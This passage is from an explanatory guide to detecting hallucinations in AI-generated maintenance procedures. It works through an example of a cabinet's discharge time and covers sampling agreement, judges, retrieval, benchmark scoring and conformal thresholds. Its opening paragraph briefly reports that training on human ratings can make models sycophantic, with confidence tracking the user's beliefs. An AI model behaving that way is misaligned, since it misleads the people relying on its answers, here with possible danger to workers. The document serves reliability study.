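Finally, the prompt may contain a false premise. If the technician asks, "How do I replace the fan after the usual 5-minute discharge?", all ten samples start from that number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, so that its confidence follows the user's beliefs instead of its chance of being right. A false premise is the easiest cause to remove, because the technician can leave the number out of the question.

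### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model can also repeat an error even when it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected factual questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, then asked the same questions within two different scenarios. In one, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a test that they only needed to pass, and the prompt contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

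Some answers that had been right were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

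Models tuned to follow instructions assigned higher probabilities to their wrong answers. About 20% of the original Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues also tested three ways of withholding uncertain answers, and the one based on the diversity of samples let through the most errors.

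These percentages come from prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so they don't show how often ordinary questions have the same effect. They also leave out every question on which the model is always wrong, such as one whose answer it learned from an outdated manual. But the experiment shows that $q$ depends on the prompt as well as the model. The cabinet model might give 5 minutes in every answer to a chatty request from a nervous apprentice and 15 minutes in every answer to a plain question, so ten samples from the first prompt alone would not reveal the difference.

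### How post-training narrows the samples

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further on example answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable results. This post-training makes the model more useful, but it also changes what agreement among its samples indicates.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the share of samples that give an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. They sampled each model at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where this share is 70%, so it would rarely be wrong when nearly all its samples agree.

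Base models with up to 70 billion parameters came close to this standard when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models didn't do so reliably, and neither did base models that reasoned before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model can predict its own answer before it starts to write. If a base model can predict how likely it is to answer "Paris", it learns to match that probability to how often the answer is correct, because a mismatch would make it worse at predicting text. Reasoning makes the final answer harder to predict, and post-training no longer rewards the match. Most people who ask for maintenance instructions use a tuned model, often one that reasons first, so unanimous samples are weaker evidence that the instructions are correct than they would be with a base model.

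Post-training can also make the samples more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this across 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between their embeddings. The final reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the final instruction-following version kept 34%. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and to 1.3 on school arithmetic.

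Some of this loss is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. On one set of programming problems, most of the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. Making the reasoning model answer directly lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore diversity.

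The answers became more similar in meaning but not in wording. On creative writing, the reasoning version used far more varied phrases than the base model, while the distance between embeddings fell by more than half. Ten cabinet samples could likewise be worded very differently and all contain the same waiting time. However, similar embeddings don't prove that the samples would agree on a number. On questions about contested values, the reasoning model's answers had similar embeddings but often contradicted each other.

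Liu connects the narrowing to uncertainty scores. Ten samples at temperature 1 formed a single group for 40% of 790 questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy is then 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. Average token entropy did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.60. A higher temperature didn't remove the problem. In a smaller test, the share of questions with a single group fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

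On 200 of the questions, the sampled answers all fell into a single group 1.0% of the time for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% of the time for the tuned version. This rate varied widely between models, at 5.5% for a tuned Llama model, 1.0% for a Mistral model, and 0.5% for Tulu 3, which is also a Llama model but had different post-training. Liu found that the loss of variety occurred mainly during training on preferred and rejected answers, while Karouzos and colleagues found that it depended on the training data at each stage.

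Liu's work is a preprint by one independent researcher using compressed versions of fairly small models. Its main grouping rule is crude because it merges any two answers that share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. "Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" and the same sentence with 15 minutes share 93%, so the rule would group them despite the dangerous disagreement. The rates therefore measure how often the wording was similar, and the rate of factual agreement could be lower. The rule was the same for the base and tuned versions of Qwen, so the difference between their rates is more reliable than either rate.

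Other work suggests that training on checkable tasks adds to the problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that much of this training no longer helps the model solve new problems, but continues to concentrate probability on the answers that were already most likely. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes keeping the reward for correct answers and adding another when a correct answer agrees with the model's other attempts or a wrong answer disagrees with them. If this works outside the training tasks, it would make errors easier to detect by sampling, but only a model's developer can apply it.

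### The argument that repetition removes errors

Some researchers reach the opposite conclusion, that repeated runs can make errors as rare as anyone wants. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give the clearest version. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and every run starts in a fresh conversation, the chance that $N$ runs are all wrong is

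$$(1-p)^N$$

The probability that all $N$ runs are wrong falls exponentially as $N$ grows, provided $p$, the chance that a single run is correct, is above zero. With $p = 0.5$, ten runs are all wrong about once in a thousand attempts. At least one of the ten is therefore almost certainly correct, and another language model acts as a judge to pick it out.

Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Answers that pass go to a further $K$ judges, who accept by majority vote with probabilities $A_K$ and $B_K$. If the program picks one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is wrong is

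$$\frac{(1-p)\,b\,B_K}{p\,a\,A_K+(1-p)\,b\,B_K}$$

If $b$ is below one half, $B_K$ shrinks exponentially as the number of judges grows.

In the original cabinet example, the model gives the correct answer, 15 minutes, with probability 0.30. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. With that judge alone, 44% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Adding a vote by 17 judges would reduce this to about 1%.

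The mathematics is correct and agrees with the calculation for repeated errors. If the model gives the same wrong time whenever it is wrong, $q$ equals $1-p$, so $(1-p)^N$ is $q^N$. Repetition works quickly when $p$ is 0.5, very slowly when $p$ is 0.01, and not at all when $p$ is zero, a case Rautenberg and Schippkus exclude by assumption.

Ten fresh conversations can be independent draws and still all be wrong, because they come from the same model with the same training. Using the model's average accuracy as $p$ is also misleading. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time overall. If it had a 90% chance of being right on every question, ten runs would all be wrong on one question in ten billion. If it always got nine questions out of ten right and always got the tenth wrong, ten runs would all be wrong on 10% of questions, and so would a thousand. Real models fall between these extremes,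 and a user can't tell which questions a model will get wrong every time.

The judges cause a similar difficulty because the formula treats every wrong answer as equally easy to reject. A judge that learned from the same outdated manuals might accept "5 minutes" 90% of the time and "15 minutes" only 10% of the time. A vote by 17 such judges would almost always accept the wrong time, and would accept the correct one in about one of 100,000 votes. Adding judges would then make the result worse. Using the model to judge its own answers adds another risk. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user provides it.

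Rautenberg and Schippkus tested their formulas on three tasks in which a small model, Qwen3 4B, had to find a particular word in a sentence, such as the sixth. Over 10,000 runs per task, the results closely matched the predictions. But the judge was a program that took the correct verdict and reversed it at random a quarter of the time, which guaranteed that its mistakes were independent, as the formula requires. The experiment therefore doesn't show that real judges make independent mistakes.

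They also limit their claims to tasks with a fixed input and a definite test of correctness, where the prompt contains the information needed to answer. A judge can then compare each answer with the prompt. The technician's question has no such source unless someone supplies the manual.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol describe a related system in which several model checkers vote on each answer, and the program generates new answers until enough checkers approve one. This can filter out occasional bad answers, but if the checkers all wrongly accept 5 minutes as enough, they will approve the first answer generated.

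### Samples from another model

One model's samples share its mistakes, so one remedy is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made repeated errors, and Llama consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. In the cabinet example, ten samples from the first model might all give 5 minutes while most from the second give 15.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) builds a detector on this idea. The detector collects samples from several models using varied prompts, and a judge then looks for passages in the original response that the samples don't support.

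Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a classifier on the second model's internal states, and combined the result with a classifier on the first model. On repeated errors, with training on the other question set, the AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Of the second models compared for checking Qwen2.5 7B, the best was large and from a different family. This method needs labelled errors and two open models, whereas comparing answers needs only access to two chatbots.

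Reporting each model's counts separately is better than pooling them. If one model gives 5 minutes in all ten of its samples and another gives 15 minutes in all ten, the pooled score is 0.5, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. Separate counts show that the two models consistently disagree, which is a clear reason to check the manual.

The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models on short factual questions, and it leaves out cases where the second model repeats the error only some of the time, so it shouldn't be used as a miss rate for maintenance work. The two models could share a much higher proportion of errors about a specialised machine, because both may have learned from the same few web pages. When the models disagree, the second model may be the one that is wrong, or it may describe another valid way to do the job.

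### Rephrasing the question

If an error depends on how a question is worded, rewording the question may expose it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. Ten samples of one prompt can therefore miss variation that two samples from each of five paraphrases would show.

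The new prompts need to differ by more than a few synonyms. For the cabinet, one prompt could ask for the whole procedure, another only for the discharge time, and a third for the conditions that make it safe to open the door. All should name the exact cabinet model, and none should suggest a number. If a prompt leaves out the cabinet model, the answers may differ because they are about different machines.

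Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors in the child's version with those in the Alice and Bob version. Of all the confident errors found in either version, between 7% and 36% appeared in both, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. That is more than chance would produce, but most confident errors still appeared in only one version.

Rephrasing is less likely to help when the model never learned the correct value. If the cabinet model has seen only the old manual, it will probably answer 5 minutes however the question is sensibly worded. *HACK* separates these errors from those where the model knows the correct value by checking whether it answers correctly when asked directly.

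### Checking against the manual

A source outside the model can expose an error that every model repeats. Retrieval-augmented generation partly automates the use of such a source. A program searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and instructs the model to answer from them.

An ordinary search for "replace the cabinet fan" may return ten passages about fans and none about electrical safety. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for offshore wind maintenance, the same setting as their earlier SafeLLM. It keeps technical manuals and safety documents in separate collections, searches both, and reserves a fixed number of places in the prompt for each. With five places, it might take two technical passages and three safety passages. An extension called SafetyClamp retrieves a larger pool of candidates and fills any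 remaining places from it.

The test used 100 maintenance questions. For each one, the researchers identified the correct technical passage and the relevant extracts from two sets of British regulations, on work equipment and on work at height. Recall is the share of questions for which the search found the required passage. These are the best results with embedding-based search, which did better than keyword search or a mixture of the two:

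| Method | Passages in the prompt | Technical recall | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 10 from one collection | 0.925 | 0.09 |
| RAGuard | 3 technical, 7 safety | 0.535 | 0.92 |
| RAGuard with SafetyClamp | 5 technical, 5 safety | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Reserving places clearly brings more safety rules into the prompt, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives safety recall as 0.04 for ordinary retrieval, 0.52 for RAGuard and 0.44 with SafetyClamp, and the abstract's claim of "more than 50%" fits these lower figures. Walker and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also chose the best of 1,330 settings on the same 100 questions, which probably makes the results in the table too favourable. By the paper's formulas, SafetyClamp has no places left to fill when five technical and five safety passages make up all ten, so it should return the same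 passages as plain RAGuard with that split. This makes its advantage in the table hard to interpret.

Safety recall counts a question as a success if the search finds at least one of the required clauses. When Walker and colleagues required all of them, the best method succeeded on only 7% of questions.

The loss of technical recall may matter more for the cabinet. General regulations on work equipment may require the technician to isolate the supply, but they won't give this cabinet's discharge time. That figure is in the manual. RAGuard found the correct technical passage for only 54% of questions, compared with 93% for ordinary retrieval. A system could therefore add several correct safety rules to the prompt and push out the manual page with the 15-minute discharge time.

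Even when the right page is in the prompt, the answer may not follow it. The model may give the value it learned in training, miss one line among ten passages, or attach the number to the wrong step. Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiment shows that a model can answer incorrectly even when the answer is in its prompt. The word that Qwen3 4B had to find was there every time, but the model gave the correct word in only 33% to 59% of runs. Qwen3 4B is a small model, counting words is an awkward task, and the prompt allowed "I don't know", so these rates don't carry over to reading a manual. Walker and colleagues measured only which passages the search found, and left the quality and safety of the resulting answers to future work.

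Retrieval can also create repeated errors. If the collection contains the old manual, the search may put its 5-minute wait into the prompt. All ten samples will then probably copy it, even if the model's answers would have varied without the manual. Agreement among samples that share the same passages mostly shows that the model copied them consistently.

For values that affect safety, the program should therefore compare the response with the manual. It can reuse the exact-quotation check for step claims, quoting from the manual and comparing the number and unit. This would catch a 5-minute wait in the response if the manual specifies 15 minutes. A qualified person still has to confirm that the manual is the current revision, that it covers this cabinet, and that the quoted sentence applies to this job.

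## Testing a detector and setting its threshold for dangerous work

A technician can look up the cabinet's waiting time in the manual in a few minutes, and a wrong waiting time could kill someone. Whoever sets up a detector has to decide how suspicious a step must be before someone checks it. Published test scores are less conclusive than they seem, though they are the obvious place to start.

### How the detectors compare

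*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 16 detectors, using 17 data sets. Four open models generated the answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Every sampling method used the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini labelled each whole answer as correct or hallucinated. The table averages the published AUROCs over the four models.

| Method | Questions | Mathematics | Science problems | Code | Summaries |
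|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Trained classifier on internal states | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

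Among the methods that need no training, a simple form of P(True), shown in the second row, did best on questions, mathematics and code. Perplexity beat both forms of SelfCheckGPT on questions, but the NLI form did better on summaries. Semantic entropy came last on three of the five tasks. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled answers from each data set and tested it on other answers from the same set, an advantage a technician wouldn't have.

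Choosing a software tool and its settings was the task most similar to filling in a value in a procedure. On that task, perplexity averaged 0.77 and the NLI form of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.64. But the right settings usually come from the user's request, and the technician's request doesn't contain the waiting time. None of the tasks involved physical work, and the four models date from 2024 and 2025.

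*HalluScan* covers even smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and 600 answers about common misconceptions, general knowledge and school science. Having the model rate each of its claims from 1 to 10 gave the highest AUROC, 0.69, ahead of agreement among five samples at 0.64. Semantic entropy reached 0.53 only after its scores were reversed, because the small models varied their answers less when they were wrong, as they would if they repeated the same errors. Agreement among samples comes first if each combination of model and subject counts equally, so the ranking isn't firm. The benchmark includes no score based on token probabilities.

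Another option is to show the text to a strong model and ask whether it contains an error. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, using their HaluCheck benchmark, which consists mainly of texts with planted errors. A correct verdict scored 1 and "uncertain" scored 0.5, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would get 50%. On English factual texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 84.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.3%.

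These percentages depend on both a model's accuracy and how often it answered "uncertain". GPT-5 mini scored 65.3%, but it answered "uncertain" for 56% of the texts and judged 84% of the rest correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 92% of the texts correctly when it gave a verdict. Locating the false passage was harder than detecting that a text contained one. The F1 score for locating it was 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

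HaluCheck also includes records of AI agents at work, in which each action depends on earlier ones, as in a procedure. The best score on these was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues didn't test any method based on sampling or token probabilities, so we can't tell from their results whether asking a strong model works better than those methods.

### How labels and length distort the scores

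A detector's score also depends on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. Many studies use ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer is "15 minutes". The wrong answer "5 minutes" matches one of its two words and scores 0.50, so it counts as correct. The right answer "Wait at least 15 minutes after switching off so that the capacitors can discharge fully" scores 0.24 because it has 13 extra words, so it counts as a hallucination.

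Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared hallucination labels from ROUGE and a GPT-4o mini judge with human judgments. Three people judged 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. The people found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the GPT-4o mini judge marked.

Switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered many detectors' scores. The AUROC of perplexity for Mistral 7B, on questions people had typed into Google, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower score. The drop is 31% relative to the original score. Semantic entropy's scores changed less, going from 0.75 to 0.76 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral.

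Answer length explains part of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector could score well by picking out long answers. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which changed no facts but raised AUROC on the Google questions from 0.85 to 0.96.

Even with the better labels, length helped identify wrong answers, because they tended to be longer. The average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral when the prompt included example answers. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 and 0.73 in the same test, so length alone provided most of the same improvement over guessing.

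A test on procedures needs the same comparison. Chang and colleagues found that longer procedures fail more often, so a program that only counted steps would pick out faulty ones better than chance. A detector's score doesn't mean much unless it is higher than that program's.

Different setups can also give the same method very different scores. Semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76 over the three question sets that Janiak and colleagues used, but 0.63 over the eight in OpenHalDet. Both studies used labels from GPT-4o mini, but their questions and numbers of samples differed.

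### What AUROC leaves out

Even a sound AUROC, measured on the right kind of procedure, wouldn't show whether a detector is fit for dangerous work. AUROC takes in every possible threshold, including those that would let half the errors through. Here are two invented detectors with the same AUROC:

- Detector A gives 80% of wrong steps a higher score than any correct step, but its scores for the other 20% look just like those of correct steps.
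- Detector B gives 80% of correct steps a lower score than any wrong step, but its scores for the other 20% look just like those of wrong steps.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the user can accept missing only 1% of the wrong steps, detector B must flag about 20% of the correct steps, while detector A must flag 95%, which is almost the same as checking everything. A sampling detector would behave like detector A if the model repeated a fifth of its errors in every sample.

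### From error rates to faulty procedures

The miss rate and false alarm rate at the chosen threshold are more useful than AUROC. The miss rate is the share of wrong steps that the detector passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. The number of misses and false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all steps that are wrong.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 steps are dangerously wrong, and a detector has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It catches 16 of the 20 errors and misses 4. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct steps, so only 16 of its 114 flags, or 14%, are right. With base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

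$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}$$

The technician follows whole procedures, so the misses add up. If the steps are independent, the chance that a procedure of $k$ steps contains at least one undetected error is

$$1-(1-bm)^k$$

The chance that a 20-step procedure contains at least one undetected error is $1-0.996^{20}$, or 7.7%, about one procedure in 13. Without a detector it would be 33%. This calculation assumes errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, but the share of procedures with at least one undetected error can't exceed 8% at these rates, because a 20-step procedure contains 0.08 undetected errors on average.

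A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The table shows the trade-off for this detector, assuming the scores of wrong and correct steps follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 steps | False alarms per 1,000 steps | Flags that are right | 20-step procedures with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
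| 50% | 1.7% | 10 | 17 | 38% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 4 | 98 | 14% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 32% | 1 | 310 | 6% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.2 | 569 | 3% | 0.4% |

This example is optimistic, because a detector with these rates would have an AUROC of 0.93, higher than any in the OpenHalDet table above. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would have to flag 54% of the correct steps to reach a miss rate of 20%. Only about one in 34 of its flags would mark a real error, and a technician might well stop checking them.

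### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should be set using procedures like those the technician will ask for, written by the same model with the same prompt and settings. Two experts should separately compare each procedure with the manual and record every wrong value, misplaced step and omission. They should also rate the harm each error could do, because a wrong discharge time should count more than a wrong cleaning cloth. If their ratings differ, it is safer to keep the more serious one.

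The labelled procedures then go into two groups, one for choosing the threshold and one for measuring the miss rate. All the steps of a procedure, and all the procedures for one type of machine, belong in the same group. Otherwise, almost identical steps can appear in both groups, which makes the measured miss rate too low. Using a single group for both purposes also makes it too low, as with the category thresholds in SafeLLM.

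One way to choose is to put a price on each outcome. Let $h_i$ be the harm from missing error $i$ and $c$ the cost of checking one flagged step. The best threshold $t$ is the one with the lowest total:

$$\text{Cost}(t)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missed}(t)} h_i + c\times\text{flags}(t)$$

The next table applies this to the four settings above, assuming that $c=1$, every error does the same harm, and an expert who checks a flagged step always finds the error.

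| Setting | Missed error costs 20 checks | Missed error costs 1,000 checks | Missed error costs 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate 50% | 227 | 10,027 | 100,027 |
| Miss rate 20% | **194** | 4,114 | 40,114 |
| Miss rate 5% | 349 | 1,329 | 10,329 |
| Miss rate 1% | 593 | **789** | 2,589 |
| Check every step | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

A miss rate of 20% is the best of these settings when an error would only spoil a cheap part, but when an error could injure someone, the best setting flags more than half of all steps. For the worst errors, checking every step against the manual is better, so the detector saves no work.

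Many people will refuse to weigh an injury against minutes of checking. They can instead set the highest miss rate they will accept for errors that could injure someone, then choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms without exceeding that rate. They can set a separate, looser threshold for errors that can only waste time or material.

Missing and misplaced steps need their own thresholds because their scores come from counts across samples and aren't comparable with the score for a wrong value. A good test result on wrong values is no evidence that the detector finds omissions.

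### How many errors a test needs

A detector can catch every error in a small test by luck. If its true miss rate is 1%, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent errors is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=299$. To claim a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 299 dangerous errors, and the detector must catch them all. If it misses one, the number needed rises to 473. If the test has only 20 errors and the detector catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

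At the base rate of 2%, finding 299 natural errors means labelling about 15,000 steps, or 750 procedures of 20 steps each. The errors also have to be independent. If the model copied 40 wrong waiting times from the same outdated manual, the detector will probably catch all of them or none, so they count as closer to one error than to 40.

Planting errors takes far less labelling, and Qiu and colleagues built most of HaluCheck this way. But planted errors make the test too easy for a sampling detector. If a tester changes a correct "15 minutes" to "5 minutes", the model's samples will still mostly contain 15, and the detector will flag the mismatch. An error that the model repeated across its samples would cause no such mismatch. Planted errors are useful for finding faults in the program, such as an NLI classifier that overlooks numbers, but the miss rate has to be measured on errors the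 model made itself.

### Conformal factuality

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of labelled examples into a guarantee about the next one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their program splits an answer into claims, scores each claim, removes those below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer. The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the remaining claims are correct, where the user chooses $\alpha$.

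The program sets the threshold using $n$ labelled answers, called the calibration set. For each answer $i$, it finds $r_i$, the lowest threshold such that it and all stricter ones leave only correct claims. The final threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest $r_i$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 answers and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 46th smallest.

The proof requires only that the new answer and the calibration answers be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new answer's $r$ is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With 50 calibration answers, the probability that it falls among the lowest 46 places is 46/51, or 90.2%. This holds even if the scores are poor, but the program then removes more text.

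Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies, 50 Google questions and 50 mathematics problems, and labelled the claims themselves. Their best score for a claim was the number of further samples, out of five, that contained it. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of errors. The method raised this to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On the Google questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

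For a procedure, removal is the wrong response to doubt. Suppose the calibrated threshold keeps only claims that at least seven of ten samples support. The cabinet response then loses its 5-minute wait, which has the support of four, and becomes:

1. Switch off the supply.
2. Lock the isolator.
3. Open the cabinet.
4. Replace the fan.

None of the remaining steps contains a false statement, so the guarantee is met, but the technician now opens the cabinet without waiting at all. The guarantee covers only what the answer contains, so even an empty answer satisfies it. With procedures, the program should mark the doubtful steps and leave them in place.

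If every sample supports an error in a calibration answer, the only threshold that makes the answer correct is one that removes all of it. When more than a share $\alpha$ of the calibration answers contain such an error, the method can meet its guarantee only by returning blank answers.

The probability is also an average over calibration sets and questions. Mohri and Hashimoto split each data set in half 1,000 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The average was close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The overall rate could be 90% even if the rate was 98% on routine jobs and only 60% on high-voltage ones. A target of 90% still allows one procedure in ten to contain a false claim. A target of 99% needs at least 99 labelled answers, and the resulting threshold might leave very little text.

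### A guarantee about false alarms

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several uncertainty scores into a detector with a guaranteed limit on how often it flags questions that the model answers correctly.

The calibration set contains only questions of that kind. For each score, the program calculates what share of the calibration questions had a value at least as high as the new question's:

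$$q=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1+n}$$

A small $q$ means the new score would be unusual for a correct answer. With several scores, one may be unusual by chance, so the program sorts the $q$ values and applies stricter limits than a single score would need. To keep the false alarm rate to at most 10% with four scores, the limits are roughly 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety margin. If the sorted values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.60, the program flags the question because the second value is below its limit.

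This calibration does not limit the miss rate, because the calibration set contains no errors. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the method missed 29% to 43% of hallucinations on conversational questions and 9% to 18% on trivia, depending on the model. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli set the final thresholds by experiment to reach the 10% rate, and they acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong theoretical guarantee.

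The labels probably favour the method too. They come from ROUGE, and a question counts as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples pass. A question with 15 right answers and five wrong ones is therefore labelled a "hallucination", even if the user received a right one. The labels thus depend partly on how much the samples vary, which is also what all four scores measure.

For dangerous work, the threshold should limit the miss rate. The same ranking argument can set such a threshold if the calibration set consists of dangerous errors. With 99 such errors, the detector flags every step that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring error. A new error from the same source then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring below all 99. This 1% is again an average over calibration sets. A particular set of 99 has a 37% chance ($0.99^{99}$) of leaving a true miss rate above 1%. Reducing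 that chance to 5% takes 299 errors, the same number as before.

### When the task changes

All these guarantees hold only if new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. If a threshold was calibrated on questions about control cabinets, its guarantee doesn't cover questions about high-voltage switchgear, where the model may have learned less and may repeat more errors. The calculation will still produce a threshold, and the output won't show that the guarantee no longer applies.

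*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that the guarantee often failed on biographies, mathematics and general questions when the calibration data came from a different distribution. Smaller changes can also cause failures. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold was meant to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. When the prompt was changed to ask for explicit reasoning, the rate was 20.3%. Recalibrating on a few hundred examples brought it down to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. Switching to more formal wording made almost no difference, so it is hard to predict which changes matter.

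*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the temperature, or the numerical precision at which the computer stores the model, can invalidate a calibration even when the questions and the prompt stay the same. The study covered eight small models and four data sets. Users of a hosted model may never learn that its precision has changed, but they can regularly run the detector on a fixed set of labelled procedures and recalibrate if the scores change.

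A threshold also becomes unreliable when the base rate of errors changes. In HalluScan, 93% of answers about misconceptions were wrong, compared with only 2.5% of answers about school science. Thresholds tuned on the misconception answers had an average F1 of 0.06 on the science answers, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. Even on the misconception answers, their F1 was 0.85, below the 0.96 for flagging everything.

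*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a partial remedy that gives more weight to calibration questions whose embeddings resemble the new question's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this method's reliability was closer to the promised level than the standard method's. Equipment manuals would be a harder test, because questions about two cabinets with different discharge times can have nearly identical embeddings.

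### What to do with a flag

When the detector flags a step, the program should withhold that step and every later step that depends on it. For example, if the waiting time before opening the cabinet is in doubt, the program should also withhold the steps for opening the cabinet and replacing the fan. This is easiest if the whole check runs before the job begins, so that no one gets a warning with the machine half dismantled.

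Next, someone looks up the disputed point in the current manual for that exact machine. The warning should name the field in doubt and show the sample counts for it, but the person follows the manual whatever the counts are.

If the manual is missing, unclear or doesn't cover the point, the worker stops the job until someone qualified to work on the equipment answers the question. "How long must this cabinet discharge?" is a better question than "Is 5 minutes enough?", because the second could lead that person to agree with the model.

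Having the model rewrite the step until the flag disappears is a bad shortcut because it selects answers the detector doesn't flag, which include errors the model repeats as well as correct values. Deleting the step is worse, as the four-step cabinet procedure showed.

A missing flag means only that a step scored below the threshold. In the example with a 20% miss rate, 886 of every 1,000 steps are unflagged, and 4 of those are dangerously wrong. A 20-step procedure with no flags therefore has a nearly 9% chance of containing at least one dangerously wrong step. The display should label unflagged steps "not checked against the manual" and avoid green ticks and words such as "verified".

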